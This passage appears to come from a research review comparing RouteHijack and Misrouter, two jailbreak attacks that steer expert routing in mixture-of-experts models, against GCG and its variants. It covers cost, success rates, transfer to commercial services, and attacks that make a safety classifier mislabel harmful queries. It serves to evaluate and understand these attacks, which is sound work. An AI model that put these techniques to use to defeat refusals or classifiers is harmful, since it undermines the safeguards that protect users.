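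RouteHijack and Misrouter thus differ from GCG in degree. Without its routing term and first phase, Misrouter would be a GCG attack with the string in front of the request. RouteHijack without its two routing terms would still be a token-probability attack, although it would lower the probability of refusal words, whereas GCG raises the probability of an agreeing opening. The output terms also matter a lot. When Xu and colleagues removed the refusal penalty, RouteHijack's average ASR fell from 69.3% to 29.1%.

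These output terms also reintroduce the difficulty that Xu and colleagues attribute to GCG, because the terms' gradients pass through every mixture-of-experts layer, including the top-K selections. Only Misrouter's first phase uses routing probabilities alone.

A routing objective can be used without GCG's search. Fei and colleagues suggest using the routing loss to choose among prompts generated by other jailbreak methods. These prompts usually read more naturally than GCG's strings and may transfer better to commercial services. Testing this would also help separate the value of the routing signal from that of the token search, but they leave it for future work.

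### Related attacks before and since

Fei and colleagues name BadMoE, a backdoor attack from 2025, as the closest earlier work. BadMoE also optimises a trigger string with a loss based on routing, to activate experts that the model rarely uses. The attacker then fine-tunes the model so that those experts respond to the trigger, which an attacker who can only supply text cannot do.

No other attack that uses only input text to weaken refusal through expert routing seems to have appeared between May and early October 2026. In October, Siddiky and colleagues cited only two works that use input alone to steer a model towards experts associated with compliance. *Trigger the Straggler* (August 2026) describes a routing attack called Load Hijack, but the attacker must change the router's weights before others use the model. A secret trigger then sends 92.3% to 95.6% of token assignments to the attacker's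 chosen experts, which overloads the processor that holds them. In a live test, this made the longest waits for a first token 1.43 times as long as with ordinary traffic. Load Hijack aims to slow the service down, and the paper doesn't test whether the same control over routing would weaken refusal.

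## Search cost and speed compared

RouteHijack needs far fewer search steps than GCG, which Xu and Belguith present as a gain in efficiency. But the computation in a step can vary, and an attacker also has work to do before the search starts. Suppose a search runs for $S$ steps, optimises one string on $n$ requests and tests $B$ candidate strings per step. Its total cost is roughly

$$C = C_{\text{prep}} + S \, n \, (B f + g)$$

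Here $f$ is the computation needed to run the model on one candidate, and $g$ is the computation needed to find the gradient for one request. $C_{\text{prep}}$ covers preparation, such as labelling the experts and tuning the objective. One attack can therefore beat another on number of steps, computation per step or total computation without beating it on the other two.

*Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (Cakar, Guan and Kehe, 2026) gives an example from the dense model Llama-2-7B-Chat. Its Soft-GCG attack keeps an output objective like GCG's, but represents each position in the suffix as a mixture of tokens. Gradient descent adjusts the mixtures and gradually sharpens each one into a single token, so the attack doesn't need to test a batch of candidates. Although both ran for 500 steps, Soft-GCG was about 43 times as fast as GCG. In longer runs, it took about 2.5 minutes, compared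 with 81 minutes for GCG on the same hardware.

### Success by search step

Xu and Belguith ran both searches for 500 steps and averaged the results over seven models. Relative loss is the current loss divided by the starting loss.

| Steps | ASR, GCG | ASR, RouteHijack | Relative loss, GCG | Relative loss, RouteHijack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.2% | 7.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 100 | 8.1% | 22.4% | 41.7% | 31.6% |
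| 200 | 11.4% | 58.7% | 35.3% | 14.8% |
| 300 | 14.5% | 69.3% | 29.1% | 8.5% |
| 400 | 18.2% | 70.1% | 16.8% | 7.9% |
| 500 | 21.9% | 70.1% | 4.5% | 7.9% |

RouteHijack did as well in 100 steps as GCG did in 500, but GCG was still improving when the search stopped. GCG's ASR rose by 3.7 points in each of the last two blocks of 100 steps, while RouteHijack's had levelled off. At that pace GCG would need about 1,300 more steps to reach 69.3%, though the pace might not last. Xu and Belguith don't report how much the results vary between repeated searches. Meade and colleagues found this variation to be a problem with GCG on dense models.

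The relative losses of the two methods can't be compared. GCG's loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, while RouteHijack's combines router probabilities with a penalty on refusal words, so a loss of 10% of the starting value means something different for each method.

Even for GCG alone, relative loss is a poor measure of progress. Suppose the loss for a target opening starts at 20. A relative loss of 29.1% would leave a loss of 5.8, and the model would produce the opening only about 0.3% of the time. With a relative loss of 4.5%, the loss would be 0.9 and the model would produce the opening about 41% of the time. GCG's ASR at step 300 may therefore be low partly because the target opening was still unlikely.

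RouteHijack's relative loss is also a poor measure of changes in routing. According to Xu and Belguith, the finished suffix reduced the probability of refusal-associated experts at the boundary token by about 29% on average. The suppression term measures that probability, so it can't explain most of the 91.5% fall in total loss. Most of the fall probably came from the refusal penalty, which can start much higher than the routing terms.

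GCG's loss fell by more than 95% on these sparse models, so top-K selection did not stop the search from optimising its objective, and the low ASR must have another cause. Xu and Belguith attribute it to the objective, since a model can begin with the target opening and then refuse or write nonsense. Alternatively, the suffix may have worked on the 16 requests used in the search but not on the 313 test requests. Reporting GCG's ASR on those 16 requests, and how often the test answers began with the target opening, would help distinguish the two explanations.

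### The shorter gradient path

Xu and Belguith attribute RouteHijack's speed to the position of the router, whose scores they describe as shallower and more responsive than the model's output. This is true of routers in early layers, but RouteHijack targets experts across the network, and the last layer's router comes after almost all the computation. If the targets are spread evenly over the layers, the average gradient path is about half as long as GCG's.

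A shorter path for part of the gradient doesn't reduce the compute per step by much. Adding a routing term takes little extra compute, because the model calculates router scores whenever it runs. But evaluating the term still requires running the model up to the last targeted layer, and RouteHijack's refusal penalty requires running the whole network to get output probabilities at several positions.

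The penalty may even make a RouteHijack step take more compute than a GCG step. GCG fixes its target opening in advance, so a single pass gives the probabilities of all its tokens. RouteHijack's penalty depends on tokens that the model generates, which it must do one at a time. Unless the implementation reuses tokens from an earlier step, it must generate some extra tokens for every candidate.

The routing terms seem to help the search. Without the refusal penalty, RouteHijack still reached an average ASR of 29.1%, compared with 14.5% for GCG after 300 steps and 21.9% after 500. But the penalty added another 40 points, and Xu and Belguith did not test it without the routing terms. Some of RouteHijack's speed could therefore come from a better output objective, because lowering the probability of refusal words may be easier than forcing a particular opening.

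Cakar and colleagues tested a similar idea on Llama-2-7B-Chat by replacing GCG's loss with a measure of refusal in the model's hidden states. They used a vector for the difference between harmful and harmless requests, like the one that Marbut and colleagues used for steering, and searched for suffixes that reduced the hidden states' component along it. The table shows the results after 200 steps, with two ways of counting success:

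| Search objective | No refusal phrase | HarmBench classifier |
|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 39% | 0% |
| GCG | 76% | 0% |
| Refusal direction, one position in layer 14 | 84% | 4% |
| Refusal direction, all layers and positions | 91% | 1% |

Both internal objectives removed more refusal phrases than GCG, which supports the idea that an internal target can guide a search well. However, the objective covering all layers removed more than the one stopping at layer 14, so a short gradient path can't be the main reason. The HarmBench classifier found almost no harmful answers with any of the suffixes. RouteHijack's results don't have this weakness, since Xu and Belguith used a safety classifier to judge the answers. But the experiment shows that an internal objective can reduce refusals quickly without producing harmful answers at nearly the same rate.

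### What Misrouter's extra phase adds

Misrouter spends 250 steps on routing alone and then 250 on routing and output together. Fei and colleagues compared this schedule with simpler ones on Qwen1.5-MoE:

| Schedule | ASR, AdvBench | ASR, StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|
| Output only | 76.0% | 63.3% |
| Routing and output together throughout | 88.0% | 73.3% |
| Routing, then output only | 88.0% | 75.0% |
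| Routing, then both together | 96.0% | 80.0% |

Fei and colleagues don't say whether every schedule had the same 500 steps. If they all did, the result would be good evidence of efficiency, because the last schedule does better with half as many steps of output optimisation. If the output-only search had only 250 steps, the full method's extra steps could explain some of the gain. Fei and colleagues also don't report success by step, so it's unclear whether Misrouter reaches a given ASR sooner than GCG or only finishes higher.

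Keeping the routing term in the second phase also gives only a small advantage in absolute terms. The published percentages suggest that the samples contain 50 AdvBench requests and 60 StrongREJECT requests. If so, the term adds four successes on AdvBench and three on StrongREJECT.

### Labelling, tuning and reuse

Neither preprint reports running time or memory use, and neither compares the attacks with equal amounts of computation. Their published settings allow a rough estimate.

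For RouteHijack, labelling the experts takes little compute compared with the 300-step search. Xu and Belguith ran each model on 1,800 texts (600 refusals, 600 harmful answers and 600 harmless texts). Each search step tests 128 candidates, and testing each on all 16 requests takes 2,048 runs. Complete answers are longer than most requests, so labelling may take as much compute as several search steps.

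Misrouter uses more data for labelling. Fei and colleagues use two collections of harmful texts, which together hold about 9,000 texts, plus ordinary questions. The attacker labels each surrogate model only once, so the labelling work per request falls as the number of attacked requests grows.

Tuning probably takes more work than labelling. Xu and Belguith searched over the weights of their three loss terms and examined failed runs to choose the promotion threshold. They also compared suffix lengths and the share of experts to target. Each setting requires its own search, and the 300 steps don't include these searches. An attacker who reuses the published settings avoids most of this work, unless a new model needs different ones.

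RouteHijack uses 300 steps to produce one suffix for many requests, while Misrouter uses 500 steps to produce a string for a single request. RouteHijack can also search separately for each request, which raised its average ASR to 80.7% on a sample of 40 requests. With the same settings, searching separately for all 313 test requests would take about 20 times as much computation as finding one universal suffix.

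### Whether GCG had a fair budget

Xu and Belguith say that they followed GCG's recommended settings, and gave it 500 steps while RouteHijack's main results used 300. The number of steps and the suffix length do match the original 2023 experiments. The number of candidates does not:

| Search for a universal suffix | Requests | Steps | Candidates per step | Total candidate runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
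| RouteHijack | 16 | 300 | 128 | 614,400 |
| GCG in RouteHijack's tests | 16 | 500 | 128 | 1,024,000 |
| GCG in 2023 | 25 | 500 | 512 | up to 6,400,000 |

The total is the product of the other columns. It is an upper limit for the 2023 search because that search added requests gradually. GCG had more candidate runs than RouteHijack, but fewer than a sixth of that limit.

A larger batch is more likely to contain a good replacement. If one in 200 possible replacements is very good, a random batch of 128 contains at least one of them 47% of the time, while a batch of 512 does so 92% of the time. RouteHijack used the same small batches as GCG, so both methods were at a disadvantage. Small batches may hurt GCG more if top-K selection makes its shortlist less reliable, because GCG then depends more on testing many candidates.

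The target opening may also have put GCG at a disadvantage. Xu and Belguith give the opening as "Sure, here is", whereas the original attack also restates the request. If they left out the restatement, GCG could have reached a low loss with a suffix that made the model answer agreeably about something else.

The two routing preprints also report GCG attack success rates that differ by 22 to 42 percentage points, depending on the model. Both tested Phi-3.5-MoE, Mixtral, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-MoE-16B on StrongREJECT requests, with Llama Guard as the main judge. Fei and colleagues got the higher rate on Phi-3.5-MoE and Qwen1.5-MoE, and Xu and Belguith got the higher rate on the other two. Some difference is expected because Fei and colleagues searched separately for each request and used a smaller sample. But a baseline that varies this much can't support a precise claim about how many times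 faster another method is.

### Improved versions of GCG

Since 2023, researchers have published more than 30 variants of GCG. *Claudini* (2026) compares many of them with equal amounts of computation. It also describes new variants that AI coding agents designed by repeatedly modifying existing attacks and testing the results. The target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, OpenAI's safety classifier based on the mixture-of-experts model GPT-OSS-20B. Each attack searches for a suffix that makes the classifier call a harmful query safe. The agents developed their methods on a single query, and the researchers then ran all the methods on 40 others, with a fixed amount of computation per attack:

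| Method | Loss on the original query | Loss on new queries | Success on new queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAO | 0.01 | 1.23 | 30% |
| MAC | 0.03 | 1.02 | 40% |
| I-GCG | 0.02 | 0.91 | 48% |
| Agent-designed, run 1 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 75% |
| Agent-designed, run 2 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 80% |

These methods all optimise token probabilities on a sparse model, so top-K selection doesn't prevent such attacks from working well. Their success rates aren't comparable with RouteHijack's, because the attacker here only needs a short, fixed verdict from a classifier, while a jailbreak has to produce a long harmful answer after the opening.

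The three older variants reached the lowest losses on the original query but did worst on the new ones, so a low loss on one query is a poor predictor of how well a method works on others.

Tuning alone can also improve the older methods. In a separate test on dense models with random target strings, *Claudini* used an automated search over settings to reduce the loss of a strong I-GCG variant on new targets from 4.02 to 2.45. The best agent-designed method, excluding one that exploited a shortcut in the test, reached 0.24 on the same model. The paper therefore warns that comparisons with untuned baselines can exaggerate the benefit of a new attack. RouteHijack's comparison has this problem, since Xu and Belguith tuned their own objective and describe no similar tuning for GCG.

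Three variants from 2024 address specific weaknesses of GCG, but neither routing preprint tests them. AttnGCG's loss includes a term for the model's attention. AdvPrefix replaces the standard opening with one chosen to suit the target model, which is directly relevant to Xu and Belguith's complaint about rigid openings. AmpleGCG trains a language model on successful suffixes to write new ones without a search.

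Xu and Belguith applied AmpleGCG's approach to RouteHijack. They searched for a suffix for each of 3,000 requests to Qwen1.5-MoE, then trained a small GPT-2 model on 2,000 of the successful suffixes to generate new ones. Its suffixes succeeded on 17.5% of StrongREJECT requests, compared with 87.2% for a single universal suffix. The generator also took far more computation to prepare than the universal suffix, which needs no new search for each request.

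## Success rates and transfer compared

Xu and Belguith report that RouteHijack succeeded on 69.3% of requests on average across seven models, compared with 21.9% for GCG. Fei and colleagues found a much smaller gap between Misrouter and GCG. Across six models, Misrouter averaged 43.0% on AdvBench and GCG averaged 31.0%. On StrongREJECT, the averages were 37.8% and 28.9%.

### Results on the same models

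Five models appear in both preprints. The table gives the attack success rates on StrongREJECT requests, which both teams used:

| Model | GCG in RouteHijack's tests | RouteHijack | GCG in Misrouter's tests | Misrouter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 | 0.0% | 70.6% | 0.0% | 5.0% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 6.2% | 34.7% | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 32.3% | 75.1% | 10.0% | 16.7% |
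| Qwen1.5-MoE | 21.1% | 87.2% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 78.6% | 89.1% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Average | 27.6% | 71.3% | 34.7% | 43.0% |

Each routing attack beat GCG on every model in its own study, including the three that the table leaves out. Misrouter also beat GCG on all six of its models with AdvBench requests, by 2 to 24 points. On the five models tested in both studies, RouteHijack's average lead over GCG was 44 points, but Misrouter's was 8.

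Misrouter's lead on a single model is often too small to mean much. Its 3.3-point lead on Phi-3.5-MoE is probably a difference of two requests out of 60. Over all six models, though, Misrouter had about 136 successes in 360 attempts and GCG had 104, a larger gap than chance would usually produce.

GCG's average success rate in Xu and Belguith's tests depends heavily on one model, DeepSeek-MoE-16B. The average over the other six models is 12.5%, and on four of the seven GCG succeeded on at most 8% of requests. The preprint's headline claim that RouteHijack is 3.2 times as successful as GCG therefore doesn't describe any single model well. The ratio is 1.1 on DeepSeek-MoE-16B and 9 on Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B.

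Fei and colleagues also tested three kinds of hand-designed prompts, which need no search. One of them, WildPrompt, uses jailbreaks shared in online communities. It averaged 37.3% on AdvBench and 34.2% on StrongREJECT, a few points behind Misrouter. On Mixtral, all three kinds succeeded on 66% to 78% of AdvBench requests, while Misrouter succeeded on 22%. Misrouter alone did better than every other method on three of the six models with AdvBench and on four with StrongREJECT. RouteHijack's tests include no hand-designed prompts, so it is unclear whether its suffixes would beat them.

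Xu and Belguith compared RouteHijack with two methods that alter the model while it runs. SAFEx had an average success rate of 33.3% and SteerMoE 17.0%, both well below RouteHijack's. This is surprising because direct intervention gives an attacker far more control than text does, but Xu and Belguith say these interventions often made the models write gibberish.

However, te Lintelo and colleagues used a stronger intervention, switching off experts, and averaged a success rate of about 68% on what appear to be the same seven models. This is close to RouteHijack's rate, but their figure allows many attempts per request, while RouteHijack uses one fixed suffix, so a similar rate is a better result for RouteHijack.

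### Differences between models

RouteHijack's success rate ranges from 34.7% on Phi-3.5-MoE to 89.1% on DeepSeek-MoE-16B. Xu and Belguith attribute this difference to the number of experts, arguing that many small experts keep refusal more separate from general language ability. The low rate on Phi-3.5-MoE is consistent with this, since it has only 16 experts per layer. Mixtral has only eight, but the attack still succeeded 75.1% of the time, which they attribute to Mixtral's weaker safety training.

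The other results give this explanation little support. Qwen3 has twice as many experts per layer as the DeepSeek model but a lower success rate, and Pangu Pro MoE, with 64 routed experts, reached only 55.9%. Misrouter's results contradict it more directly, with 50.0% on Phi-3.5-MoE and 5.0% on Qwen3.

Both routing attacks did best on Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-MoE-16B, which date from early 2024. For the other models tested in both studies, the order differs between the attacks. RouteHijack did worst on Phi-3.5-MoE, where Misrouter had its third-best result. The order therefore seems to depend on the attack or the test conditions as well as on the model.

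### The conflict over Qwen3

The reported results differ most on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507. RouteHijack succeeded on 70.6% of StrongREJECT requests, while Misrouter succeeded on 5.0% of StrongREJECT requests and 2.0% of AdvBench requests. Both teams name the same version of the model and use the same main judge.

The gap is too large to be explained by the small sample. If Misrouter's true success rate were 70%, we would expect about 42 successes in 60 requests, but there were only three. The search mode makes the gap even harder to explain, because Misrouter had the easier task of finding a separate string for each request and was allowed more steps.

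Two differences between the attacks may partly explain the gap between RouteHijack's and Misrouter's success rates. RouteHijack labels its experts from complete answers, and it penalises refusal words. When Xu and Belguith replaced the answer-based labels with prompt-based ones, RouteHijack's rate on Qwen3 fell to 35.8%. Without the refusal penalty, it fell to 30.3%. Misrouter takes some of its labels from bare requests and uses a target opening like GCG's, so it lacks both advantages. Removing both might bring RouteHijack close to Misrouter's rate, but Xu and Belguith only removed one at a time. GCG scored zero on Qwen3 in both studies, which suggests that a target opening is a particularly poor objective for this model.

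Attack settings also strongly affect success rates. When Xu and Belguith halved the number of target experts, RouteHijack's success rate on Qwen3 dropped from 70.6% to 18.4%. RouteHijack's suffix is also twice as long as Misrouter's string, and Xu and Belguith found that shorter suffixes worked less well. Fei and colleagues used largely the same configuration for all models, which may suit Qwen3 poorly.

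Misrouter's search evidently changed this model's routing only slightly more than GCG, which doesn't target routing. On StrongREJECT requests, the routing loss was 12.84 with no attack, 11.92 with GCG and 11.75 with Misrouter. One kind of hand-designed prompt lowered the loss much further, to 9.72, but succeeded on only 1.7% of requests, so a better search for Misrouter's chosen routing pattern might not have raised the success rate much.

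RouteHijack's figure could also be too high. Xu and Belguith compared several sizes for the set of target experts, and the success rates for the best size match their main results on every model. They apparently chose this size using the same requests on which they report results, which tends to inflate the success rate. That could explain some of the 66-point gap but is unlikely to explain most of it. Running both attacks on Qwen3 with the same requests, message format and judge would show whether the gap comes from the attacks or the test conditions.

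### Why GCG's scores differ

The two studies report similar GCG success rates only for Qwen3. Fei and colleagues searched for a separate suffix for each request, which could explain their higher rates on Phi-3.5-MoE and Qwen1.5-MoE, but not why Xu and Belguith's universal suffix did better on Mixtral and DeepSeek-MoE-16B. Universal suffixes sometimes do better, as GCG's did on Llama 2 in 2023, but luck may also be involved. Each of Xu and Belguith's rates apparently depends on a single search, and testing the suffix on more requests can't reduce the uncertainty this causes. Searching per request averages out the luck over 50 or 60 searches.

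Sample size can't explain the differences on Mixtral and DeepSeek-MoE-16B. GCG's six successes in 60 attempts on Mixtral are consistent with a true rate of up to about 20%, well below the other study's 32.3%. On DeepSeek-MoE-16B, 32 successes in 60 attempts are consistent with a true rate of about 41% to 65%, also below the other study's 78.6%.

The test conditions must also have differed, because the studies' results for Mixtral differ even without an attack. Mixtral gave harmful answers to 14.6% of unmodified StrongREJECT requests in Xu and Belguith's tests, but to 1.7% (one of 60) in Fei and colleagues'. If the true rate were 14.6%, a random sample of 60 requests would produce one or fewer harmful answers less than 0.1% of the time. The difference could come from the randomness setting, the system prompt, the message format, or how Fei and colleagues chose their sample, but the preprints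 give too little detail to tell.

The judging procedure is a less likely cause. Xu and Belguith's human checks remove false positives, which should lower their rates, but their rates on Mixtral are higher.

These differences matter most for comparisons between the studies. Each study tested GCG and its routing attack under the same conditions, so the conclusion that the routing attacks did better is safer than any comparison of RouteHijack with Misrouter.

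### Universal and individual suffixes

RouteHijack's average success rate rose from 69.3% with a universal suffix to 80.7% when Xu and Belguith searched for a separate suffix for each request. They measured the higher rate on 40 random requests, each tried on seven models, and 226 of the 280 attempts succeeded. They don't give the universal suffix's rate on those 40 requests, so some of the 11-point difference may come from which requests were sampled.

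The universal figure is the more impressive of the two because at least 297 of the 313 test requests were not used in the search. RouteHijack kept about six-sevenths of its success with one suffix for every request, which suggests that the suffix weakens refusal in general and doesn't depend much on a request's wording.

Xu and Belguith ran GCG only in universal mode. The nearest comparison for individual suffixes comes from Fei and colleagues, who ran separate GCG searches and got an average success rate of 34.7% on the five shared models. RouteHijack's rate was 80.7%, but the requests and test conditions differ.

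### Transfer to related models

Xu and Belguith optimised universal suffixes on three source models and tried them, unchanged, on five related ones:

| Source family | Target model | Request alone | With RouteHijack suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, an earlier version | 6.4% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3 | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | 0.6% | 27.8% |
| Mixtral | notux-8x7b-v1, tuned on human preferences | 23.9% | 41.7% |
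| Qwen1.5-MoE | Version tuned for code | 88.9% | 95.9% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | Version tuned on wikiHow articles | 18.5% | 83.3% |
| Average | | 27.7% | 61.2% |

The version tuned for code had already lost nearly all its safety training, so its results are weak evidence about transfer. Across the other targets, the suffix raises the average success rate from 12.4% to 52.6%. The Thinking model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, was more resistant than the other Qwen3 target, and the suffix worked on it less than half as often as on the source model.

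These tests include no GCG suffixes, so they can't show that routing-level attacks transfer better than token-probability attacks. GCG is a strong baseline for transfer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, for example, optimises GCG suffixes on a base model and applies them to its fine-tuned versions as one of its standard safety tests, because earlier work had shown that suffixes can transfer this way.

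Fei and colleagues did include GCG when they tried strings from six open-weight models on fine-tuned versions of the same models. They also tested FFA, a hand-designed method that asks the model for a procedure that is supposedly false but realistic. The model tends to treat such a request as harmless and may then reveal real steps. The averages on AdvBench are:

| Attack | Original models | Fine-tuned versions |
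|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 3.0% | 8.0% |
| GCG | 31.0% | 29.0% |
| Misrouter | 43.0% | 38.0% |
| FFA | 36.0% | 47.0% |
| Misrouter with FFA | about 60% | 68.7% |

Fine-tuning itself weakened refusal in some models, so the fair measure is each attack's gain in success rate over the bare request. GCG's gain fell from 28 points to 21 and Misrouter's from 40 to 30, so both kept three-quarters of their original gain. Misrouter still had the higher success rate on the fine-tuned versions, but only because it started higher. These figures don't support Fei and colleagues' argument that attacks on routing should transfer better.

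Two of the target models appear in both preprints, though with different test requests. On notux, RouteHijack raised the success rate by 18 points and Misrouter by 16. On the wikiHow version of Qwen1.5-MoE, RouteHijack raised it by 65 points and Misrouter by 56. The two methods' gains are much closer on these models than on Qwen3. GCG raised the rate by 12 points on notux and 42 on Qwen1.5-MoE.

### From text to images

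Xu and Belguith also tried RouteHijack on three vision-language models built on mixture-of-experts language models. They searched for the suffix using text, then submitted the request and suffix together as a single image. The average success rate rose from 2.47% to 38.7%. The two Qwen3.5 models, released in early 2026, went from 0% to 35.3% and 31.7%, and Kimi-VL went from 7.4% to 49.2%.

It is unclear how much of this gain comes from the suffix. Xu and Belguith present the prompt as a picture of text, which earlier researchers had already used as a jailbreak. If the baseline was the request as plain text, switching to a picture could account for part of the increase, but the preprint doesn't specify the baseline's format. Testing a picture of the request without the suffix, and another with a meaningless string of the same length, would separate the two effects.

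The mechanism is also less clear for images than for text. The search chooses tokens for their effect on the router, but a vision encoder turns the picture into hidden states that replace those tokens. Xu and Belguith say that the suffix manipulates the routing of these visual states, but they report no router measurements for the three models.

### Commercial services

Only Fei and colleagues tested commercial services. For each service they prepared the attack on one open-weight surrogate model from the same developer. The table gives success rates on AdvBench, followed by those on StrongREJECT:

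| Service | Request alone | GCG | Misrouter | FFA | Misrouter with FFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 1.7% | 2.0% / 5.0% | 18.0% / 5.0% |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 1.7% | 6.0% / 8.3% |
| Phi-4 | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 6.0% / 1.7% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 10.0% / 3.3% |
| Mistral-Large-2512 | 6.0% / 6.7% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 10.0% / 8.3% | 92.0% / 93.3% | 96.0% / 93.3% |
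| Qwen-Turbo | 2.0% / 1.7% | 0.0% / 1.7% | 8.0% / 5.0% | 20.0% / 28.3% | 26.0% / 31.7% |
| DeepSeek-Chat-V3 | 2.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 1.7% | 2.0% / 3.3% | 96.0% / 83.3% | 96.0% / 85.0% |
| Average | 1.7% / 1.4% | 0.0% / 0.6% | 4.3% / 3.3% | 35.0% / 35.3% | 42.0% / 37.8% |

Neither token search transferred well. Over both sets of requests, Misrouter succeeded about 25 times in 660 attempts, compared with 10 for the bare requests and two for GCG. GCG's strings apparently made some services more likely to refuse. Misrouter lost more than 90% of the gain it had on the surrogates.

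GCG's result is far below the 2023 transfer rates on early commercial models. Newer safety training may be one reason. Another is that Fei and colleagues built each string from one request and one surrogate, rather than from multiple requests and models as in 2023, which makes it easier for the search to exploit quirks of that surrogate. Misrouter had the same limitation, and Fei and colleagues suggest using several surrogates in future work.

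Misrouter did better when combined with FFA, reaching an average success rate of 39.7%. FFA alone reached about 35%, so adding Misrouter's string gained between 4 and 5 points, or about 30 successes in 660 attempts. The gain is small but may well be real, because the combination never did worse than FFA alone on any service. Fei and colleagues report a larger increase, from 20.8%, but that figure is roughly the average of all four baseline methods, including GCG's near-zero result.

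Fei and colleagues didn't combine FFA with GCG or with a random string, so it is unclear whether targeting routing contributed to the 30 extra successes. Success counts for any method that uses FFA are also uncertain, because the judge could count a wrong, useless procedure as a success if it looks dangerous enough.

Fei and colleagues describe all six targets as mixture-of-experts models, but Microsoft describes Phi-4 as a dense model with 14 billion parameters, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed the design of GPT-4o mini. About seven of the 30 extra successes came from Phi-4 and eight from GPT-4o mini. Phi-4 has no expert routing to steer, so the string must have worked on it in some other way, and it could have worked the same way on the other services.

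Mistral-Large-2512 and DeepSeek-Chat-V3 are mixture-of-experts models. On those two, Misrouter alone succeeded in about 13 of 220 attempts, compared with eight for the unmodified requests. FFA alone succeeded on more than 80% of requests, which left little room for improvement when it was combined with Misrouter.

Routing attacks should also transfer poorly between separately trained models. Fine-tuning starts from the original weights, so each expert usually keeps much the same role. Experts in separately trained models have no such correspondence, even when the same company trains both. A suffix that steers tokens away from certain experts in DeepSeek-MoE-16B would not steer them away from any particular experts in DeepSeek-Chat-V3, unless the two routers happen to respond to the same features of the text.

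### Models outside the tests

The seven text models in RouteHijack's main tests came out between December 2023 and July 2025, and the largest has 80.4 billion parameters. Neither preprint tests DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is about 20 times as large and might be harder to steer because it assigns experts by a fixed rule in its first few layers. The two Qwen3.5 vision-language models are the only ones that either preprint identifies as 2026 releases. Neither preprint includes a model from Anthropic or Google.

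GPT-OSS-20B is the most resistant of the recent models on which GCG has been independently checked. GCG's success rate on it was zero in Fei and colleagues' tests and 4.0% in Tan and colleagues' tests, which used a different judge. Misrouter reached 24.0% on AdvBench and 11.7% on StrongREJECT. Xu and Belguith didn't test this model, so we can't use it to tell whether RouteHijack's higher success rates extend beyond the models they chose.

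The published success rates for both routing attacks come from the teams that designed them. Fei and colleagues link to their code and configuration files, with harmful material removed, which should help others repeat their tests. Qwen3 would be the most useful model to test first, since the two attacks differ most on it.

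## Whether the change in routing explains the success

RouteHijack and Misrouter change which experts a model uses and make it comply more often, but the first change may not cause the second. Both preprints favour a routing explanation, in which the added string steers tokens away from refusal-associated experts and the model complies because those experts no longer process them. A hidden-state explanation is that the string changes the hidden state at the boundary token, which weakens refusal and also happens to change the router's scores. An output-target explanation is that the routing terms add little, and the attacks beat GCG because they search for a better kind of output.

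Each of these explanations can be partly right. The routing and hidden-state explanations are especially hard to separate because text can change the routing only by changing the hidden state, so a measured change in routing is compatible with both.

### Routing before and after the attack

Xu and Belguith measured how RouteHijack's suffix changed the use of its target experts. They compared the experts' combined probability at the boundary token, before top-K selection, and counted how often the router selected those experts over the whole answer.

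| Model | Refusal-associated, boundary token | Compliance-associated, boundary token | Refusal-associated, whole answer | Compliance-associated, whole answer | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | −65.70% | +49.75% | −30.85% | +12.29% | 70.6% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | −7.29% | +3.92% | −8.67% | +22.17% | 34.7% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | −30.70% | +25.56% | −6.98% | +4.12% | 75.1% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | −31.25% | +38.97% | −66.78% | +57.00% | 87.2% |
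| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | −30.54% | +37.21% | −17.49% | +19.64% | 89.1% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | +4.64% | +2.58% | −6.90% | +10.64% | 72.2% |
| Pangu Pro MoE | −40.39% | +41.61% | −26.42% | +34.25% | 55.9% |
| Average | −28.75% | +28.51% | −23.44% | +22.87% | 69.3% |

Xu and Belguith describe the average as a shift of nearly 30% of the probability mass, but the figures seem to be relative changes, so the shift is probably smaller. If the refusal-associated experts started with a combined probability of 0.30, a fall of 28.75% would leave them with 0.21.

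The suffix clearly changes routing at the boundary token on most models, but models with a larger change don't reliably have a higher ASR. Across the seven models, the correlation between the fall in refusal-associated probability and the ASR is only about 0.25, and without Phi-3.5-MoE it is slightly negative. A comparison of seven models that differ in many other ways can't show whether the change in routing explains the success. A better test would compare the many suffixes that a search produces as it runs on a single model.

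The measurements also lack a control. Any added text changes the hidden state at the boundary token, but Xu and Belguith don't report how much a GCG suffix or a random string of the same length would change the routing. If the boundary token is the last token of the suffix, they are comparing two different tokens, which the router would probably score differently even if the suffix had no effect on refusal.

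The whole-answer figures are even weaker evidence that the change in routing causes the attack to succeed. Xu and Belguith chose these experts because the router selects them more often in refusals than in harmful answers, or the reverse. Any method that replaces refusals with harmful answers should therefore produce the same pattern, including one that writes the start of the answer for the model without targeting the router.

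### The exception of Hunyuan-A13B

On Hunyuan-A13B, the refusal-associated experts gained probability at the boundary token, yet the attack succeeded on 72.2% of requests. Xu and Belguith attribute this to a delayed shift in routing. In their account, the refusal penalty kept the model from refusing immediately, so it began with a compliant preamble. Later tokens attended to that preamble, and their routing gradually moved towards compliance-associated experts.

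This account is plausible, but it attributes the attack's success mainly to the output term. On this account, the model starts to comply first and the routing changes afterwards, as it might after a successful GCG attack. Whole-answer averages can't confirm this order. Confirming it would require measuring the routing at each answer token and comparing it with the routing for the same answer without the suffix. If the two match, the compliant text alone explains the later routing.

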